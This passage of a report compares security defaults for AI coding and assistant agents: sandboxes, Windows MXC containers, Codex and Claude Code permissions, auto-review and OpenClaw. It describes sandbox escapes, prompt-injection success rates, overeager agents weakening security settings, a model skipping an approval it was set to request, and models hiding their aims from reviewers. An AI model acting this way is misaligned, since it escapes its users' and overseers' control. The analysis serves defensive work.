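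### Other sandboxes

Deployers who dislike NVIDIA's choices can use another product. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), which Kudelski Security published on 23 November 2026, compares OpenShell with nono, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox.

These products isolate an agent from the computer in different ways. nono restricts a program running directly on the user's system. It is lightweight and needs little setup, but the agent shares the computer's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let the agent escape. Microsandbox runs the agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which adds a barrier but also uses some memory and adds complexity. OpenShell can use either containers, which share the kernel, or virtual machines, so two deployers with identical policies may have quite different protection against an escape.

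OpenShell's gateway is most useful to an organisation that wants to manage many agents from one place. A developer running a single agent on a laptop gets less from it and may reasonably prefer something simpler. Whichever product they choose will come with default rules that someone else wrote, and the agent will usually have its own set too.

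## Windows: agent permissions set by the operating system

Windows already decides which files and devices each program can use, so Microsoft can restrict agents at a lower level than most sandbox makers. NVIDIA depends on this too, since OpenShell on Windows runs on Microsoft's containers. Microsoft's first design for agents, in late 2025, gave them their own accounts. In 2026 it added Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let an agent's developer specify the access each task needs.

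### An account for the agent

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* introduced Copilot Actions, an agent that uses a PC by clicking, typing and scrolling. Microsoft planned to offer it first to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows, and left it off by default.

Someone first has to turn on a setting called "Experimental agentic features". Windows then creates a standard user account for the agent. The same account rules that have long kept people who share a computer out of each other's files keep the agent out of most of its user's files. The separate account also lets Windows record which actions were the agent's. The agent works in its own workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so it sees little of what the user is doing.

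According to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn the setting on, but it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. The agent can use any app installed for all users and open any folder shared with all accounts. It could also open six of the user's personal folders.

### Six folders, then a prompt

The six folders are Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos, where many people keep nearly all their personal files. If the web shop's developer had saved the tax return in Documents, the agent could have read it. The server login keys would probably have been safer, because they are usually in a hidden folder elsewhere in the user's profile.

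Microsoft's October announcement was inconsistent about what an agent could access by default. Microsoft promised that an agent would get only the resources the user explicitly gave it, but also said that during the preview Copilot Actions would have access to folders such as Documents and Pictures, and would need the user's authorisation only for data outside them. A person who turns on an experimental feature hasn't necessarily decided to share six folders, though Microsoft may have counted turning on the setting as explicit permission.

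The first version of the support page was also vague. Microsoft wrote that agents "typically get access to known folders or specific shared folders", but did not list them. It updated the page on 17 November, when the feature began to reach Insiders. A forum tutorial, *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, preserves wording from before the consent step. The tutorial lists all six folders and states that Windows grants agents read and write access to them when the setting is on. Users could limit this access only by turning the whole setting off.

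Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) quickly reported the folder access on 18 November, and PC Gamer ran a story about bots rummaging through people's files.

Microsoft updated the support page again on 5 December to say that, starting with preview build 26100.7344, Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests files from the six folders. On each agent's settings page, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice covers all six folders together, so a user who wants an agent to sort holiday photos must also give it access to Documents.

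Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (17 December 2025) reports that Microsoft updated the document after Windows Latest asked for a statement. This is decent evidence that press attention affected the wording or its timing, but it doesn't establish that the criticism caused the change. The note at the top of the support page instead attributes the 5 December update to Windows' new support for tool connectors in the workspace.

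Microsoft may well have been working on the new prompt before anyone complained. The prompt required new software, only 18 days separated the two updates, and Microsoft had already promised in October to add finer controls during the preview. The criticism came before the documented change, but Microsoft might have added the prompt without it.

The default probably changed, at least for people with the newer builds. Windows Latest described the earlier documentation as unclear, but the November wording matched what Microsoft had announced in October.

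### Tool connectors

Agents can also reach data through connectors, programs that use MCP to link agents to apps and services. Windows has a registry where developers can list their connectors. Microsoft built a proxy into this system to handle consent, keep records and enforce containment.

Since build 26100.7344, registered connectors run inside the agent workspace by default, and Windows asks the user before an agent can run them. The user can then go to a particular agent's settings page and enable the connectors it needs.

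A developer can give a connector broader access by skipping the registry and adding it directly to a harness, which starts the connector like any other program under the user's own account. The Windows proxy then cannot prompt for consent, and the connector can open whatever the user can open.

Containment can stop an email connector from reading the Pictures folder, but the connector still needs to read email, and a manipulated agent could misuse that access.

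### Declaring what a task needs

The agent workspace was a poor fit for coding agents, which run many short commands in the user's own session. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced an early preview of MXC to contain such commands. MXC became generally available on 7 October.

Microsoft's announcement of the general release, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website by changing files in its repository. The agent may also need to read the production server's configuration, but it shouldn't edit it. Without a container, the agent might edit the configuration to finish the job faster, and break the live site. With MXC, the developer can make the repository writable and the configuration read-only.

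The harness sends MXC a command and a policy that lists which folders the command may read or change and what network access it has. The policy can also cover the clipboard and display. Origin, a software company that examined the code, says MXC then picks a container type, translates the policy into that container's controls, runs the command and returns the output. If a test in the web shop's repository tried to open the tax return, Windows would block it. As with OpenShell, the agent can't edit the policy.

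MXC therefore has no equivalent of OpenShell's default policy, which lists approved services. Microsoft provides the enforcement mechanism, and each agent's developer decides which permissions to request. OpenAI develops Codex, so a deployer who keeps Codex's default settings inherits OpenAI's choices, even though Windows enforces them.

A policy can also set a default for outbound network connections, and the sample code in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) sets it to "deny". The sample that Microsoft published with the preview also turned off outbound access. Developers often start by copying sample code, so these examples could be influential. But a developer whose agent has to download packages can write a looser policy, and the user may never see it.

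In June, even a strict policy might not have worked as written. According to Microsoft's notes, the preview could not yet block outbound traffic on Windows or filter it by host. Microsoft also warned that some policies were "overly permissive" and that nobody should treat MXC as a security boundary yet. That same month, it announced that OpenClaw could run "securely" on Windows using MXC, which was hard to reconcile with that warning.

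Version 1.0 improved considerably on the preview. For example, Windows can now enforce a list of forbidden folders. But CodeReport Global points out that the claims about enforcement are Microsoft's own and that general availability isn't a security certification. It advises developers to test the exact version of Windows and type of container they plan to use.

### Types of isolation

MXC can use the same kind of policy with several types of container.

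| Type | How it separates the agent | Best suited to | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process container | Restricts a program's files and network access within the user's session | Coding agents and short commands | Generally available, and the default on Windows 11 |
| Session container | Gives the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard | Long jobs that run alongside the user's work | Offered on Windows |
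| Linux container | Runs Linux tools inside WSL, the Linux environment in Windows | Agents built for Linux | Offered on Windows |
| Micro-VM | Runs the agent in a small virtual machine | Sensitive data and untrusted code | Experimental |

A process container starts quickly, which matters when an agent runs hundreds of commands in a job. But like nono, it shares the computer's kernel, so it offers weaker protection against an escape than a virtual machine. Microsoft plans to offer micro-VMs partly because research has shown AI models getting better at escaping sandboxes. Micro-VMs would be the strongest of the four types, but they were still experimental when the others were ready for wider use.

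A company can also move the whole agent off the employee's computer. Windows 365 for Agents, a separate Microsoft service, runs it on a cloud PC that the company can discard if an attacker takes control. This protects the files on the employee's computer, but not any customer records the company has copied to the cloud PC for the agent to use.

None of these containers can limit what an agent does with its access token on another company's service, so the developer still has to restrict the token itself.

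### A ceiling set by the employer

Companies manage their Windows computers with Intune, a Microsoft service that sends out settings and checks whether devices follow them. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, published in November 2026, describes a policy that limits what an agent can request through MXC.

An administrator marks folders as denied, read-only or read-write, and decides whether agents may connect to the network. These settings form a cap that can apply to all known agents that use MXC or to a specific one. When an agent asks for a container, Windows compares the request with the cap. It grants requests within the cap and refuses the rest, giving the agent enough information to adjust.

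Suppose the web shop's developer works for a company that lets agents change the repository but not connect to outside sites. Codex requests a container with both kinds of access, and Windows denies the request. Codex then requests one without network access, and Windows grants it. Codex can now fix the date function but can't download the missing package, so the developer has to install it or ask the administrator for an exception.

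This makes the developer's policy a default under a mandatory limit. OpenShell's policy prover does a similar comparison in advance, but Windows does it when the agent requests a container, so an administrator doesn't have to review each agent's policy beforehand.

But few companies could use the cap by December. In June, Windows Mode's *Build 2026* reported that MXC would be integrated in July with Agent 365, Microsoft's service for finding and managing a company's agents. On 9 October, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) still described the Intune policies as coming "soon". On 20 November, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) reported that the policies were in private preview.

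Other controls were further along.

| Control | What it does | Latest reported status, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent discovery in Agent 365 | Shows administrators which supported agents are on Windows computers | Available, with gaps in coverage |
| Intune limits on WSL containers | Turns these Linux containers off or restricts where their software comes from | Available |
| Software compliance policy | Cuts a computer off from company resources if it has a forbidden app | Public preview |
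| Agent containment policy | Caps what agents can request through MXC | Private preview |
| Agent identity through Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service | Distinguishes an agent's actions from its user's | Announced |

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* that the limits on WSL containers had shipped by the end of September. These limits are useful but cover only agents and tools that run in those containers.

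The missing identity controls also leave a gap. Nair gives the example of a company that blocks a user from its resources because the user's computer doesn't meet its security rules. The user might get around the block by asking an agent to fetch information from the inbox.

### Agents that don't use the containers

MXC restricts only the code that a developer chooses to run inside it. Windows applies the employer's cap only to requests for a container. An agent that never requests one has all the access of the user's own account, unless its harness or another security product limits it.

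Agents that support MXC can have quite different levels of protection, because parts of an agent may run outside it. In Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the example coding agent runs in the user's session, and only its tool calls and the code it executes can go into containers. When GitHub first offered local sandboxes for Copilot, its coding agent, shell commands ran inside them but MCP servers did not.

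An employer's main alternative is to keep the agent off the computer or restrict what a computer with the agent installed can access. Under the software compliance policy, a computer with a forbidden app loses access to protected company resources, even while the app isn't running. Access can return once the employee uninstalls the app and the computer passes a new check.

The preview of this policy can't select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone programs, though, and developers often install coding agents in these forms. An employee could avoid the rule unintentionally by following an agent's normal installation instructions. Companies can block programs with older Windows tools such as App Control for Business, but this takes more work than setting a cap, and it removes the agent instead of making it safer.

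### Who may run code in the Windows kernel

Microsoft's rules for agents will also affect its competitors, as its rules for the Windows kernel did. Code in the kernel can observe or block almost anything that other programs do. Antivirus companies wanted this access so that their products could catch malware early and keep it from switching them off.

Microsoft added PatchGuard to 64-bit versions of Windows to stop other companies from altering the kernel. PatchGuard crashes the computer if it detects tampering. In 2006, before the launch of Windows Vista, the antivirus makers Symantec and McAfee complained that PatchGuard would weaken their products just as Microsoft was starting to sell its own. The European Commission took an interest, and Microsoft agreed to build interfaces that other security companies could use.

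Microsoft made a broader promise in December 2009, when it settled a European competition case about Internet Explorer. In a public undertaking, it agreed to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products relied on and let competing products use them. The European Commission welcomed the undertaking, which it called informal, and noted that other companies could enforce it privately.

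On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Part of its product ran in the Windows kernel, so the error crashed whole computers instead of a single program, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

A Microsoft spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company's agreement with the Commission prevented it from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off macOS. Apple began moving other companies' security products out of its kernel in 2019 and gave them a separate interface. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements as long as it followed competition law, and that Microsoft had never raised the issue with it.

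The Commission had the better argument about the text of the undertaking. It required equal access, so Microsoft could have moved its rivals' security products out of the kernel if it had moved its own, Defender, too. This would have been difficult in practice, because Microsoft would first have had to build an interface that worked well enough for all of them.

Rivals worried that Microsoft would use the outage to gain an advantage. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, warned regulators in August 2024 that the world wouldn't be safer if only Microsoft could protect Windows computers effectively. The antivirus maker ESET supported changes that made Windows more stable, but insisted that security products keep the option of kernel access. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, but ESET's concern was also technical, because an interface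 outside the kernel might give security software less information or make that software easier for malware to disable.

In June 2025, Microsoft announced a private preview of new interfaces for running security products outside the kernel. It worked on the interfaces with companies including CrowdStrike, ESET and Bitdefender. Vendors could still use kernel drivers at that stage.

### What this means for rival agents

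Agents don't normally need to run in the kernel. They need access to files, apps and sometimes the screen, and a mistake by an agent with ordinary privileges is much less likely to crash the whole computer than a mistake in kernel code. This weakens any argument that Microsoft must keep rival agents further from the system than its own. Prompt injection is a better reason for strict limits, but Copilot is vulnerable to it too.

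The principle of equal access carries over fairly well to agents. If Copilot can use a Windows feature to search files or change settings, a rival would want the same feature on the same terms. It would also want the employer's cap to apply to Microsoft's agents. The security part of the 2009 undertaking covered security products, so it wouldn't settle such a dispute. A rival would have to rely on general competition law or on Microsoft's duties as a gatekeeper.

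Several of Microsoft's choices make exclusion less likely. The MXC code is public, and other companies can build on it. Millward lists Codex, OpenClaw and the coding service Replit among the products that supported MXC in October. The Intune cap also applies to Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot command-line agent.

But Microsoft's own products and partners have tended to come first. Copilot Actions used the agent workspace while other developers were still waiting for a private preview. The Intune cap initially covers only two agents, GitHub Copilot's and OpenAI's, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. In October, Claude Code was still among the products that Millward expected to support MXC later.

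A cautious company might allow only agents that it can cap, which at first would limit it to those two. Anthropic can fix part of the problem by adding MXC support to Claude Code, but the cap also depends on Microsoft Defender recognising the agent. Anthropic could lose customers if that recognition were delayed, even if Microsoft never blocked Claude Code or treated it differently in any written policy.

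Home users, who have no employer limiting an agent's permissions, may prefer an agent that can open every file, and developers can offer one by not using MXC. Microsoft could require containers for every agent, but Windows would first have to distinguish agents from other programs that run commands. The requirement would also give Microsoft much more control over which rival agents work on Windows.

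## Codex and Claude Code: defaults chosen by the model companies

Microsoft's containers leave each agent's developer to decide which permissions to request. OpenAI develops Codex and Anthropic develops Claude Code, and both companies also make the models that drive their agents. The biggest difference between their defaults is that OpenAI turns Codex's sandbox on, while Anthropic leaves Claude Code's off.

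### What each agent can do when first installed

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* set out Codex's defaults in May 2026. The main defaults still applied in October, when Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes Claude Code's sandbox as of December 2026, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the approval prompts people get without it.

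| Setting | Codex | Claude Code as installed | Claude Code with its sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | On | Off | On, but not on native Windows |
| Reading files | Almost anywhere on the computer | Allowed without a prompt | Most of the computer, including files that hold login keys |
| Writing files | The project folder and temporary folders | After approval | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
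| Network access for commands | Off | After approval of the command | Through a proxy whose allowlist starts empty |
| When a person must approve | To write outside the project or use the network | Before edits and most commands | As without the sandbox, unless the user chooses auto-allow mode |
| What administrators can lock | Sandbox modes, network destinations, web search and who reviews requests | Company-wide settings that override the developer's own | The same |

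In the web shop's bug fix, Codex could read the repository, run the tests and edit the date function without asking. It would stop to ask when it needed the network to download the missing package. It would probably stop again before recording the fix in the project's history, because OpenAI makes the folder that holds the history read-only. This protects the developer's ability to undo a bad edit. In a folder with no history, Codex recommends read-only mode.

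Claude Code, as installed, would read the code freely but ask before running the tests and before editing the function. Turning on the sandbox would remove the prompt for the tests only if the developer also chose auto-allow mode. Anthropic's default therefore relies mostly on the developer's attention, while OpenAI's relies on a boundary that the operating system enforces.

Neither sandbox hides the login keys for the shop's servers. OpenAI says Codex can read files "almost anywhere", and Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can read credential files. These commands also inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables, which are values a program passes to the programs it starts. Broad read access is convenient because compilers and packages are scattered across the disk, but a test rarely needs a server key. Anthropic lets users block these files, and it could probably block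 the most common ones by default without breaking much.

By default, the network limit protects the keys. A planted instruction might get a sandboxed command to read a key, but the command couldn't send it anywhere without further permission. A developer who opens the network to download one package gives up much of this protection.

The other two agents in Cornelißen's comparison also differ. GitHub's Copilot leaves its sandbox off, while Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, turns its sandbox on in its recommended mode and lets commands reach common package sources. That access would spare the web shop's developer a prompt, but those sources also deliver code written by strangers.

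Both companies set tighter limits when the agent runs on their own servers. Codex's cloud version has network access and any stored secrets while it sets up a project, then removes the secrets and normally goes offline before the agent starts. Claude Code on the web keeps code-hosting credentials outside the sandbox. A proxy adds them to the agent's requests and can check that the agent submits work only to the right branch. These limits are easier to set in the cloud, where the company can prepare a clean machine for each job, than on a laptop that already holds its owner's files.

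### Tools the sandbox doesn't cover

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. The sandbox setting "denyRead" can stop shell commands from opening the key file, but not the built-in Read tool. The sandbox's list of allowed sites doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages either. Anthropic's documentation describes both gaps, but someone who knew only the name of the setting could easily miss them.

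Local MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside tools, also run outside Claude Code's sandbox, with the user's full access. GitHub originally left them out of Copilot's sandbox too, but Cornelißen found that by October Copilot ran them inside it by default. So Copilot's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, but it then covers more than Claude Code's.

Codex always asks before making an outside tool call labelled as destructive, but this protection depends on the tool's maker labelling the call correctly. By default, Codex searches OpenAI's stored index of the web instead of opening live pages, which gives attackers fewer chances to plant instructions. Full access mode turns off the sandbox and the approval prompts and switches searches to live results, so a developer who only wanted fewer prompts also loses the sandbox and the stored index.

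### What Anthropic learned from approval prompts

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files but needed approval to write, run commands or use the network. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because the average user was a developer who could understand a command. But approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as prompts increased.

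The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people had stopped reading the requests. If 93% of the requests were harmless, someone who read every one carefully would approve the same share. A better test would measure how many harmful requests people refuse, as the Android researchers tried to do by asking whether each request was expected.

In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They may have been watching its general direction instead of checking every step, which seems reasonable for a small bug fix. Anthropic doubts this approach will work as commands get longer and people run several agents at once.

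Anthropic then added the sandbox, which cut permission prompts by 84%, so users could give each remaining prompt more thought. But that figure measures interruptions, and the effect on safety depends on whether the sandbox blocks what a careful person would have refused. The sandbox also helps only those who turn it on. If agent users keep defaults as often as people do in other settings, many may still be relying on prompts that Anthropic found unreliable.

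Anthropic has practical reasons to leave Claude Code's sandbox off by default. It doesn't work on native Windows, and some development tools fail inside it. A new user whose first task failed because of the sandbox might turn it off for good. But OpenAI accepted similar risks with Codex and also built a sandbox for native Windows. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described file and network limits on all three desktop systems. Anthropic's own figures make a good case for turning its sandbox on by default, at least on Macs and Linux.

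Anthropic chose a much firmer boundary for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach the folders the user selects but not the rest of the computer. Anthropic reasons that typical Cowork users can't judge a shell command, so administrators should set a boundary that is always on. That is sensible, but the argument for an always-on boundary seems to apply to developers too. The 93% figure came from Claude Code, most of whose users can judge a shell command, and their expertise didn't prevent approval fatigue.

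Cowork's stronger isolation has caused problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but these are less useful than live monitoring for stopping an attack.

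### Why users loosened Codex's defaults

OpenAI's strict default caused the opposite problem. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex users became frustrated when harmless network requests and simple scripts had to wait for approval, and some switched to full access.

Others kept the sandbox but wrote rules that let large groups of commands run outside it. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Like NVIDIA's Python rule in OpenShell, that rule covers any Python script, so little of the sandbox's protection remains. One person had allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no prompts.

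These people worked at OpenAI and presumably knew more about the risks than most Codex users. The finding is therefore good evidence that a strict default can lead some of the people it is meant to protect to abandon it. OpenAI hasn't published the share of users who chose full access, so we can't say how much protection users lost this way.

Counting settings could also give the wrong answer, because someone with the Python rule still has the sandbox on and would appear to have kept the default. An accurate count would have to include the exceptions people had added. OpenAI recommends narrow exceptions, such as a rule for the command that runs a project's tests.

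### Letting a second model decide

In April 2026, OpenAI released auto-review, which has a second AI agent, instead of the user, review Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. The main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat a boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only decides whether to allow a particular action.

If Codex asks to download the web shop's missing package, the reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened transcript of the session. It considers what the developer wanted and how much harm the action could do, applies a written policy, and returns a decision with its reasons. Codex downloads the package if the reviewer approves. Otherwise, Codex must find a safer approach or ask the developer, and its instructions forbid it to reach the same result through a workaround.

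According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops working on the current request if the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The developer can approve a refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without auto-review, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three.

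Across a larger sample of real requests, the reviewer approved 99.1%. This measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The researchers tested safety on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting to finish a task. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories: running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data to outside sites. When the researchers added deletions and data tampering, the refusal rate fell to 90.2%, although they judged that most of the missed cases weren't serious.

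Suppose, hypothetically, that one in every 1,000 requests is overeager. Out of a million requests, the reviewer would refuse about 9,000. At the 90.3% rate, it would stop 903 of the 1,000 overeager actions and let 97 through. Only about one refusal in ten would stop an overeager action, so developers might come to see refusals as a nuisance too.

Whether 97 is too many depends on how many of the 1,000 a human reviewer would have missed. A fresh, careful developer might have missed hardly any, but one who had already approved forty requests that morning might have missed several hundred. Trębacz and colleagues do not report testing people on the same cases. Doing so would help settle the argument over auto-review more than further improving its score.

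Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code also uses a model to decide on approvals, and Anthropic says it catches about 83% of overeager behaviour before it happens. The two companies used different tests, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. Anthropic also found that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

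Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Both companies have found cases where their safeguards allowed actions they should have blocked.

Codex's reviewer may be easier to manipulate than the critic in Chrome's agent. Codex's reviewer sees tool output, which can include text an attacker wrote, while Chrome's critic sees no unfiltered web content. But the extra context probably helps Codex's reviewer work out what the user wanted.

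Auto-review also doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, so Codex could introduce a security flaw into the shop's code without triggering a review. Trębacz and colleagues add that auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do damage within the sandbox.

### Is automatic review becoming the default?

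Trębacz and colleagues called auto-review "a safer default", but users had to turn it on, and it was still off by default when Michael and Roesner tested Codex in May and June 2026. Inside OpenAI, auto-review already accounted for most use of the desktop version by the end of April, measured by the amount of text the models processed. Cursor has gone further. Its recommended mode includes a model that reviews actions, though Cursor warns that this model isn't a security boundary.

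So automatic review has spread partly through recommendations and employers' settings, which can influence people as much as the default OpenAI ships. For example, a new employee whose company has turned on auto-review starts with it on.

The model companies have a commercial interest in agents that rarely stop, because those agents can work for longer and use more of the model. The reviews also count towards Codex usage, and OpenAI writes the policy that determines how often the reviewer approves an agent's actions. But OpenAI would also lose business if the reviewer let an agent wipe a customer's database. It publishes the default policy, so customers can check its judgement, and lets them replace part of it.

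### Evidence from outside the companies

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Codex and Cowork but not Claude Code. They found that people often had to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely control. Codex did comparatively well because its reviewer is a visible setting that people can turn off. But the setting covers every tool in a session, so the web shop's developer couldn't use automatic review for package downloads while approving each message personally.

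Anthropic's Claude chatbot was less transparent. With a permission set to "Needs approval", it sometimes decided that it didn't need to ask, and it created an email draft without doing so. The only other choices were to always allow the action or block it. In Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. When a user returned to an old session, the agent still had its old permissions, much like the forgotten approvals that Android now removes.

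None of the 21 academic proposals reviewed is a ready-made replacement. Twelve reduced the work of setting permissions, eleven based their rules on formal methods, and twelve enforced rules without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none did all three. Most commercial agents let people change or revoke a permission later, while only six of the proposals clearly do.

All but one of the proposals also assume that the agent's provider can be trusted. That assumption is convenient for OpenAI and Anthropic, which write the default permissions and receive much of what their agents read. When Codex opens the shop's customer records to find the cause of a crash, the relevant text goes to OpenAI's model. Turning off network access for commands stops the agent from sending the records to a stranger, but OpenAI still receives that text.

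Michael and Roesner tested the products as users and treated all five as closed-source. Their criticism about transparency applies less to Codex, because anyone can read its reviewer's default policy. The agents received several months of updates after the tests, so individual faults may have been fixed, but the products' later documentation still described a choice between frequent prompts and automatic review.

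*AI Coding Agent Permissions* (CodeReport Global, 2026), a survey of 203 coding-agent users in November 2026, found that people who review code carefully often pay less attention to actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure is self-reported and does not measure how often anything went wrong.

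Still, the result is plausible, because the finished code is what a developer has to submit and defend. Reading a correct fix to the date function doesn't reveal whether the agent also read the server keys, so a developer who checks every line of the fix may feel in control of the agent without having looked at most of what it did.

### How a setting reaches the developer

Companies can take some of these choices away from developers. OpenAI (2026) describes doing this for its own staff's use of Codex, with two kinds of configuration file. One contains settings that developers can change, and the other contains requirements that administrators set and developers can't override.

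The requirements permit only two sandbox modes, read-only and writing within the project. Developers at OpenAI can switch between these but can't choose full access. The requirements also limit web searches to OpenAI's stored index, allow some internet destinations and block others. Codex needs approval to reach an unfamiliar site.

A company that adopts the same arrangement adds a mandatory limit between OpenAI's defaults and the developer's settings. The web shop's administrator might let agents reach only one package site, and a developer could then keep network access off or turn it on for that site alone. The administrator can set different rules for different teams, and can send them from the cloud or place them on each computer. The rules apply in the desktop app, the terminal and code editors.

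OpenAI's published example may become a default, because administrators who are new to Codex are likely to start from a configuration that OpenAI says it uses. The example turns on auto-review and adds a general development folder to the places Codex may write. That suits staff who work on several projects at once, but a small company that copied the folder setting would give every agent write access to more code than most jobs need.

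An administrator who writes an allowlist has to consider what each site lets an agent do, as well as who runs it. Anthropic concluded from its own experience that allowing a site means allowing every function an agent can reach there, including uploads.

OpenAI can also give companies logs of Codex's approval decisions and blocked connections. An employer could use them to see whether people were approving everything or repeatedly running into a rule that didn't suit their work. If companies pooled these logs, the data could finally show how many deployers keep the shipped settings.

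### Settings that have no effect

A company can write a sensible policy and get no protection from it because the setting that enforces it is off. Codex, for example, has separate switches for network access and for the proxy that enforces the list of permitted sites, and both are off by default. If the web shop's developer turns on network access and lists a package site but forgets to turn on the proxy, commands can connect to any site, not just the listed one.

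Turning on the network but not the proxy is a mistake that's hard to notice, because the package downloads and the tests pass. The reverse is safer and easier to notice because the download fails. Administrators can prevent the first mistake by configuring the proxy in the company's requirements, which don't depend on the developer's switch.

Claude Code has a similar pitfall for companies that use several operating systems. Even if an employer turns on the sandbox for everyone, developers on native Windows won't have it, because Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed there. They would have to run Claude Code inside Windows' Linux environment to get the same protection as colleagues on a Mac.

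Codex's Linux sandbox can fail inside a container if the container blocks the system features it needs. In that case, OpenAI recommends running Codex with full access and relying on the container for isolation. A properly configured container gives substantial protection, but a malicious project could still steal anything inside it, including Codex's own credentials, so OpenAI advises doing this only with trusted repositories. On an ordinary laptop, the same full-access setting removes the sandbox without replacing it, so an administrator can't judge a configuration file without knowing where the agent will run.

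The best way to check a policy is to try something it forbids. OpenAI provides a command that runs other programs under Codex's sandbox rules, so an administrator can try to write outside the project or contact a blocked site before giving the agent real work.

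## OpenClaw and the Model Context Protocol: defaults in open-source agent software

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which defaults ship in Codex and Claude Code. Community projects have less control over their defaults, at least in principle, because anyone may copy the code, change a setting and publish the result. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and MCP, the standard that connects agents to outside tools, both spread quickly this way, and their defaults spread with them.

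### What OpenClaw is and how fast it grew

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A program called the gateway receives each message, passes it to whichever AI model the user has chosen, and carries out the model's requests. OpenClaw can read email, control a browser and run commands, depending on what the user connects. The web shop's owner could text it from a train and ask it to restart the server.

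The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 2,151 commits (recorded code changes) in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026. ClawHub, the public registry for sharing OpenClaw skills, grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June. Growth then slowed, and the registry had 68,096 listings by mid-July.

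### What a plain installation allows

| Setting | January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Optional | Still optional in the June release |
| Commands on the user's own machine | Allowed while the sandbox is off | Allowed without approval prompts (May) |
| Connections to the gateway | From the same machine only | The same, except that container images accept outside connections (October) |
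| Gateway authentication | Users could switch it off | Token or password required since the end of January |

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026), a file from 12 January, states that tools run directly on the user's machine when the sandbox is off. The documentation in OpenClaw's June release has the same wording. This default made all five of Pirch and colleagues' attacks on the host system possible.

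OpenClaw's sandbox has fairly strict settings when users turn it on. In April, it ran commands in a Docker container with no network connection and no access to the agent's usual working folder unless the user granted it. But the maintainers left the sandbox off by default, and many people will never turn it on.

In May, OpenClaw's maintainers described running commands without approval prompts as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They assume that one trusted person controls each gateway and wants the agent to work without interruption. That makes sense for the owner's instructions, but the agent also reads email from strangers. The maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection unless the reporter shows that the attack bypasses authentication, a policy or a sandbox. A default installation has no sandbox and no approval prompts, so there is little to stop a planted instruction.

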